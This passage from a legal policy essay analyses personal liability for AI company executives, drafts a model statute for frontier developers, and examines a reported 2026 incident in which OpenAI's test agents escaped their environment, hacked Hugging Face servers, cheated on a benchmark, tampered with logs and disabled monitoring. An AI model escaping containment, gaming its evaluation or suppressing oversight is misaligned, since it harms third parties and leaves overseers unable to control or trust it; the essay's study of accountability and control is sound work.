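Record-keeping can also take the place of safety work. A year after the Korean Act took effect, 이용관 (2023), a bereaved father who campaigns for safer workplaces, accused companies in *중대재해처벌법 시행1년 토론회 자료집* of concentrating on weakening the law and sparing their leaders punishment instead of preventing accidents. He was arguing as a campaigner, but the finding about work intensity is consistent with his complaint, since writing a safety manual costs a company less than slowing down production. For an AI developer, the cheaper option would be to produce more safety documentation and keep the original release date. Courts do not have to accept such documentation, as Kang Dong-seok's conviction over the death at the SPL factory showed.

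A company might also prepare a scapegoat by giving a junior person the title of safety chief but no power, then letting that person take the punishment. Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment showed how readily blame shifts in this way. The British commission whose report led to the Senior Managers Regime worried about the opposite, that shared responsibility belongs to nobody: "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Writing down each senior manager's responsibilities beforehand helps with both problems, because the company cannot choose the culprit after an accident. It does not help if the document names someone who could not have stopped the release, so liability has to depend on actual power, as the Korean Supreme Court now requires.

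Able people may refuse a job that could send them to prison. Before the British regime began, there was concern that it would put off outside candidates for senior jobs. The Prudential Regulation Authority later heard that firms might be tempted to propose people who resembled previous jobholders, because they would be easier to get approved. It received 1,360 applications for approval in the year to September 2020, so the jobs still attracted candidates, but nobody can count the people who were put off applying. In AI, founders who run their own companies are unlikely to resign over personal liability. A chief safety officer is more likely to, because they have less power and usually less to gain. This is a good reason to make liability heavier for people with more authority, including the chief executive.

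### Insurance and indemnity

A chief executive who loses in court may not have to pay personally. The company can indemnify the executive for legal costs and damages, or buy directors' and officers' insurance to cover them. If these arrangements cover everything, the executive loses little except time and reputation.

Delaware law lets a company indemnify an officer who acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct was in the company's interests, or at least not against them. In a criminal case, the officer must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. If the company sues the officer, or shareholders sue on its behalf, the company can normally reimburse legal costs but not damages, because it would be paying the damages to itself. The company may also buy insurance, even for losses it could not lawfully reimburse. The hypothetical chief executive would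 therefore probably be covered for a careless but honest decision to release the agent, which is the most likely basis for the hospital's claim.

Deliberate wrongdoing is harder to insure. California does not allow an insurer to pay for a loss that the insured person caused wilfully. Policies for directors and officers usually exclude fraud and deliberate crime, but the exclusion often applies only after a court makes a final finding, so the insurer pays for lawyers until then. These policies also commonly exclude claims for bodily injury and physical damage, which companies insure separately. Whether insurance covers an injured patient's claim against the chief executive might therefore depend on the company's general liability policy, and whether that policy covers AI.

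Some insurers may be adding "absolute AI" exclusions to directors' and officers' policies, according to AI CERTs, a training company that benefits when executives worry about AI. Executives without insurance would rely on the company's indemnity, which could be worthless if the same accident bankrupted the company. They would then be personally exposed, but the hospital would probably collect less, because few people could pay even a small part of $200 million.

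Some legal systems deal with this by treating penalties differently from compensation. Under New Zealand's 2015 Act, insurance against the Act's fines has no effect, so Tony Gibson could not have insured himself against his. In Britain, a company can indemnify its directors against many claims by outsiders but not against criminal fines or regulators' penalties, and the Financial Conduct Authority bars firms from paying the fines it imposes on their staff. In *Cohen v. Viray* (2010), a US federal appeals court refused to let a company indemnify executives who had to return bonuses under Sarbanes-Oxley. This division is sensible because insurance for damages gets victims paid, while a fine paid by an insurer does little to deter the executive. Nobody can insure against a prison sentence, which may be why the DeCosters' short prison terms attracted far more attention than their fines.

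## How a non-delegation rule would work for frontier AI developers

The British and South Korean evidence gives a legislature little reason to expect that punishing executives more heavily will prevent accidents by itself. It is more encouraging about a smaller effect: personal duties seem to change how companies staff and fund their safety work. A rule for frontier AI developers should therefore concentrate on what the person in charge has to do before a model runs, and use penalties as a backstop. A statute might read:

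1. The developer must register the person who has final authority over training, releasing, running and stopping its models. If a group has that authority, the developer must register every member. If the entry is missing or wrong, the chief executive of the ultimate parent company becomes an accountable officer too.
2. An accountable officer may give any safety task to someone else but keeps the duties in part 3.
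3. Before approving the training, internal use or release of a model, and for as long as it runs, the accountable officer must take reasonable steps to:
   - understand the worst harm the model could do and what the tests left out;
   - make sure that the tested version matches the approved one, including its tools and internet access;
   - give the people in charge of safety enough authority, money and staff, including the power to stop a model without asking first;
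   - receive serious warnings by at least one route that bypasses those people;
   - keep the number, speed and access of AI agents within what the developer can monitor and stop.
4. Before each approval, the accountable officer must sign a statement of the steps taken and the known gaps.
5. An officer who carelessly breaks part 3 owes a penalty that no company or insurer may pay. An officer who breaks it recklessly, or who signs a statement knowing it to be false, commits a crime.
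6. An officer may reasonably rely on expert judgement. It is not a defence in itself that the officer delegated the work, that an outsider audited it, that another company in the group ran the model, that staff followed a safety framework, or that the AI system acted by itself.
7. The developer must keep the records behind each statement for ten years. If a record is missing, a court in a civil case may infer that the step never happened.
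8. The developer and its parent company must compensate anyone who suffers harm, including financial loss, because of carelessness in the safety work, whoever did that work.

Most parts of this clause come from other fields.

### Naming the right person

Part 1 follows the rule for airlines, whose accountable executive must have final authority and control the money. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, has a weaker rule. It would make large developers register three points of contact, but the main one would be responsible only for "receiving inquiries", so a company could give that job to a junior lawyer.

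Meta would probably register Mark Zuckerberg alone. Anthropic would register its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, because they decide jointly. OpenAI is a harder case because its chief executive decides on releases, but a committee of the nonprofit's board can reportedly halt them. The committee's members therefore share final authority and would also have to register.

If part-time directors had to be registered, some might resign rather than risk a personal penalty, and the company would lose its strongest internal check. But if they were exempt, a committee that never looked at anything would face no penalty. Part 3 helps, because the reasonable steps for someone who can only block a release are fewer than for someone who chooses its date. Lower maximum penalties for these directors would also help.

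### Duties that stay at the top

Part 3 is short because an executive with twenty personal duties will end up signing forms for most of them. Italy's workplace safety code has only two duties that an employer cannot delegate. A chief executive can also carry out the duties in Part 3 without technical training.

What counts as a reasonable step will often depend on what other companies knew. Under the version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature published on 5 June 2024, a developer could exempt a model from most of the bill's duties if it judged the model not to be hazardous, but the exemption failed if the developer overlooked a foreseeable weakness in its testing. A weakness was foreseeable if a standards body or another developer of a comparable model had already identified it. This would prevent a company from using ignorance of a well-known problem as an excuse. Read literally,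 it would also cover a weakness that a rival had found but kept private, which the developer could not have known about. A legislature that borrowed the rule should limit it to published findings and to warnings the developer received.

The same version of SB 1047 required developers to share anonymous staff complaints with "nonconflicted" officers and directors at least once a quarter. The "nonconflicted" requirement is worth copying because it would prevent a complaint about the chief safety officer from going only to that officer. Quarterly reporting is too slow for a company that tests an agent for two weeks and then sells it, so serious warnings should reach the accountable officer before the next approval.

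### Fault, penalties and compensation

The model clause uses a different standard for each of its three purposes. To compensate victims, part 8 makes the company pay for harm caused by anyone's carelessness in the safety work. Officers can be penalized for careless ignorance, because that threat should make them find things out. Prison is only for people who lied or who knew of a serious risk and took it without good reason.

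A legislature could copy *Park* and make any officer who had the power to prevent the harm criminally liable. That would be simpler to enforce, but it would treat an officer who checked everything the same as one who checked nothing. A rule that punished only knowing misconduct would give officers a reason to avoid learning about problems.

There is a good case for stricter company liability than part 8 imposes. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that hacking laws can fail against AI companies because prosecutors have to prove intent. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. The hospital would then not have to work out which of the company's employees or testers had been careless. The officer could still be held to a carelessness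 standard, because making a company pay compensation does not imply that anyone deserves punishment.

### Excuses and records

Part 6 rules out five excuses as complete defences: the chief executive's four, and the claim that the AI system acted by itself, which California already bars. Some of them can still count as evidence. For example, an outside test or a good framework can help to show that the officer took reasonable steps. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 had a sensible way to give frameworks this kind of weight. A new state office would have drafted model jury instructions based on factors such as how rigorous the developer's safety protocol was, how it compared with those of similar companies, and whether following it in full might have avoided the harm.

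The most useful records are those made before anyone knows the outcome. They include the test report with its stated limits, staff warnings and the replies to them, refused requests for money or time, the times at which monitors raised alarms and people responded, and the agents' own logs. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, recommended to the same Senate subcommittee that companies preserve agents' "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log every incident of agents misbehaving and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

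The inference in part 7 gives companies a reason to put warnings in writing. It applies only in civil cases, because prosecutors should have to prove guilt with more than a missing document.

### What legislators have proposed

SB 1047 came closest to requiring a signed statement. Under its June 2024 version, the developer of a potentially hazardous model had to submit an annual certificate of compliance, under penalty of perjury, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The signer had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities and the test results, and assess the risk that the safety protocol would be insufficient even if everyone followed it. That last requirement improves on Sarbanes-Oxley because it makes the signer think about how the plan could fail.

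The certificate was weak because a chief technology officer may not have the final say, and a yearly signature comes too late for many releases. Perjury generally requires a knowing falsehood, but California law treats an unqualified statement that the signer does not know to be true as one, so an officer who signed without checking would have taken some risk. Lawmakers removed the perjury penalty in August 2024 but kept a signed statement of compliance. The governor vetoed the bill the following month.

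The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, addresses hacking by AI agents. According to MeriTalk, it would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, to people and companies that knowingly run an agent that "recklessly" causes damage. That wording leaves unclear who has to be reckless, since an agent has no legal state of mind. Hawley's own outline is clearer. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he wants to make users liable for deploying agents recklessly.

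Developers would face a different test, under which they would be criminally and civilly liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. "Had reason to know" is close to negligence, which is unusually demanding for a criminal law. The test would fit the invented case well, because the staff memo gave the company reason to know. Hawley used the example of an agent that crashes a hospital emergency room.

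Murphy said the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time". A company cannot go to prison, so this is true only if the bill's definition of a developer includes individuals, or if prosecutors can charge executives for taking part in the company's offence. In the second case, an executive who merely failed to ask questions might avoid liability. As of 9 November, Dickinson Wright still described the proposal as something that would matter "if it passes". The existing hacking law lets anyone who loses at least $5,000 sue an intentional intruder, so a version that did not require proof of intent could help the hospital a great deal.

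The FRONTIER Act bill has the clearest personal penalty. Anyone who wilfully violated an emergency order from the commerce secretary, or wilfully directed, induced or procured a violation, could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. This would clearly cover a chief executive who told engineers to keep a model running despite such an order. The company could also owe up to $10 million for each day of violation.

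However, this clause only punishes people who defy an order from the secretary, so carelessly releasing a dangerous model before the secretary has acted would not break it. The first order would normally come after notice and a chance to fix the problem, and would lapse within 45 days unless the secretary issued a final one. In the invented case there was no order, so the chief executive would not be liable under this clause. Representative Trahan's rewrite may also change the clause.

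The Senate was considering a broader duty in the autumn. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported on 15 September that negotiators were debating whether to require AI companies to show that they take reasonable precautions, with the commerce secretary able to request proof. That resembles part 3 of the model clause, but the duty would belong to the company. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that the subcommittee hearing two weeks later ended without agreement on what to do next.

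| Proposal | Who is personally exposed | For what | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 version | The senior officer who signs | A false certificate | Lawmakers dropped the perjury penalty, then the governor vetoed the bill |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Company heads, according to Murphy | Missing safeguards against hacking by agents | Announced in October 2026, not law |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Anyone who wilfully breaches an emergency order or directs a breach | Defying the government | Under revision, not law |
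| Senate duty of care | Nobody, in the outline that Reuters described | Not applicable | Still under negotiation in September 2026 |

### Four rules for one break-in

The invented case shows how much depends on the choice of rule. The table assumes that a statute already covers a $200 million break-in.

| Rule | Chief executive | Chief safety officer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict officer liability | Liable, because refusing the release would have prevented the harm | Liable only if the post carried the power to prevent the harm | Gains nothing directly, since any fine goes to the state |
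| Due diligence | Probably liable for not asking about the internet tools and for having only one route for warnings | Liable if the law treats the post as an officer's | Can use the findings in its own lawsuit |
| Signed certification | Liable for a careless false statement, but not under a law that requires a knowing lie | Exposed for letting the chief executive sign something the memo contradicted | Can show the jury what the company certified |
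| Safe harbour | Protected only if the law covers officers as well as the company | Same as the chief executive | May lose its claim against the company |

Strict liability gives the oddest result, because the chief executive who never received the warning would be guilty, while the chief safety officer who withheld it might escape liability for lack of authority. Due diligence divides the fault more sensibly, but only if the chief safety officer also has a duty to pass on what they know.

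Suppose the memo had reached the chief executive, who released the agent anyway. Under strict liability, the result would be the same. Under a due diligence rule, liability would depend on what the chief executive did after receiving the memo, and a quick, honest investigation that found no problem might still be enough. A certificate that left out the memo would now be a knowing lie. The company would probably lose any safe harbour that excluded recklessness, as SB 3444 in Illinois does.

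If the outsiders had instead tested the finished agent, including its internet tools, and found nothing, the chief executive would have a good defense against the due diligence charge on testing. There would still be no route for warnings, and whether that mattered would depend on what the memo's author had seen that the testers had not. The chief executive would still be liable under a strict liability rule, despite having done almost everything one could ask.

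If the chief safety officer could veto releases, the officer would share final authority, and hiding the memo would be a breach of part 3 by someone on the register. The chief executive would also remain accountable, because the release needed approval from both.

If the company had never released the agent, and it had attacked the hospital during an internal test, a rule that applies only to products would not cover the case, because nobody would have approved a release. The model clause therefore covers training and internal use. Such a case occurred at OpenAI in July 2026.

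### Hugging Face: who knew what

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measure how well an AI agent can exploit software flaws. The models were running "under reduced safeguards", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents broke out and searched Hugging Face for the answers, apparently guessing it might store them. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from 9 to 13 July. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content the attacker reached was five datasets apparently connected with such tests, so the harm was far smaller than in the invented case.

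The warnings came well before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Models under test used a flaw to reach the open internet | An internal team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents using an improvised message board to move around the network | On-call staff, who let the evaluation continue |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server | The staff who patched it before evaluations resumed on 7 July |
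| 9 to 13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face and ran code on 41 of its production servers | OpenAI, only after the fact |

The May and June entries, and the number of servers, come from The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered its agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, "with the benefit of hindsight". That qualification is fair up to a point, since warnings look clearer afterwards, but nobody needs hindsight to see that a sealed test has failed when an agent reaches the internet from it.

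The on-call staff could have stopped the evaluation on 27 June, and whoever approved its restart on 7 July could have refused. OpenAI also had a better safeguard available. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the guardrails it uses for its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Detection alone might not have been enough, though, because the evaluation continued after the June alert. A statute should therefore require work to stop automatically after an escape until someone with authority signs for a restart.

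The outside investigation cannot establish which managers knew. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises how about 1,200 agents found a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system and tamper with its logs. The analysis is valuable for understanding AI systems, but it does not cover the May escape or the June decision. A court trying to establish what Sam Altman and the board's safety committee knew would need OpenAI's internal messages from the six weeks before 7 July. Altman declined Hawley's invitation to the September hearing, which OpenAI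 said had arrived only the Friday before.

California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, could produce those messages. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, the Los Angeles Times reports. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape while assuring the public of strict controls and constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

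According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint names no executive but includes 100 "Does", placeholders for people or companies the state may name later. The state seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. At the maximum, each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents, or $44 million if it counted 17,600 separate actions, and a company of OpenAI's size would notice only the larger amount.

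Florida's suit does name Altman, but it began before the attack and originally concerned ChatGPT. PPC Land (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation among the claims. Florida has since expanded its case to cover AI agents. According to Dickinson Wright, the complaint mentions AI developers' investigations of products escaping their test environments, and the state wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. Altman could therefore have to defend himself personally over some of the conduct that California blames only on companies.

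The model clause would have required an accountable officer to certify, before the July evaluations, that they knew what the reduced safeguards left exposed and that OpenAI could detect and stop an escape. If the officer knew about the May escape, signing without a fix would look reckless. If not, the regulator would ask why nobody had told the person who approves the tests. One bad decision by on-call staff on a night in June would not by itself make the officer careless. Three warnings in six weeks, none of which permanently stopped the work, would be much harder to explain.

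### Can anyone supervise thousands of agents?

An accountable officer could reply that no human can watch what these systems do. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the senators that the speed and volume of agents' activity often make detailed human supervision impossible, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. That monitoring can also fail. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's discovery that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and the company's own research finding that more capable models were harder to supervise.

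Painter is right, and it would be absurd to punish an officer for missing one command among thousands. But the officer did not have to start 1,200 agents, give them a reduced set of safeguards or connect them to shared infrastructure. People make those decisions in advance, at human speed. If a company knows that it cannot supervise a certain number of agents with a certain kind of access, it has reason to run fewer of them or give them less access. *Park* excuses an officer who was powerless to prevent the violation, but an officer who could have declined to start the agents was not powerless.

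Financial regulators have already dealt with this problem in trading software, which acts far too quickly for anyone to approve each order. A 2010 US rule requires brokers with direct access to the markets to have automatic limits that block dangerous orders, and their chief executives must certify every year that the controls comply. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital sent millions of orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer requests, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined the company $12 million for breaking the rule. The software's speed was no excuse, because the rule was written for software too fast for people to check each order. However, the Commission charged no executive, so requiring a chief executive's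 signature does not guarantee that regulators will hold that person responsible.

If the answer to Painter's point were taken too far, it would forbid most automation, since people rarely watch every step a machine takes. The last item in part 3 requires less, and an officer could satisfy it with tested automatic stops, tight limits on what agents can reach, and monitors that the agents cannot switch off. OpenAI's Control Room can cut off a research job within 35 seconds of an order, which makes it harder for any developer to argue that stopping large numbers of agents is technically impossible. These precautions will slow some research, and Republican senators at the September hearing worried about losing ground to China. But OpenAI's pause from 20 September to 1 October suggests that a company may lose the time anyway after an escape.

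The hardest case is an officer who did all of this but whose agents still escaped by deceiving the monitors in a way nobody had seen before. That officer was not careless and should owe no penalty. The hospital would also get no compensation under part 8, because nobody was careless. It would be compensated only if the company were strictly liable, as Ohm proposes.
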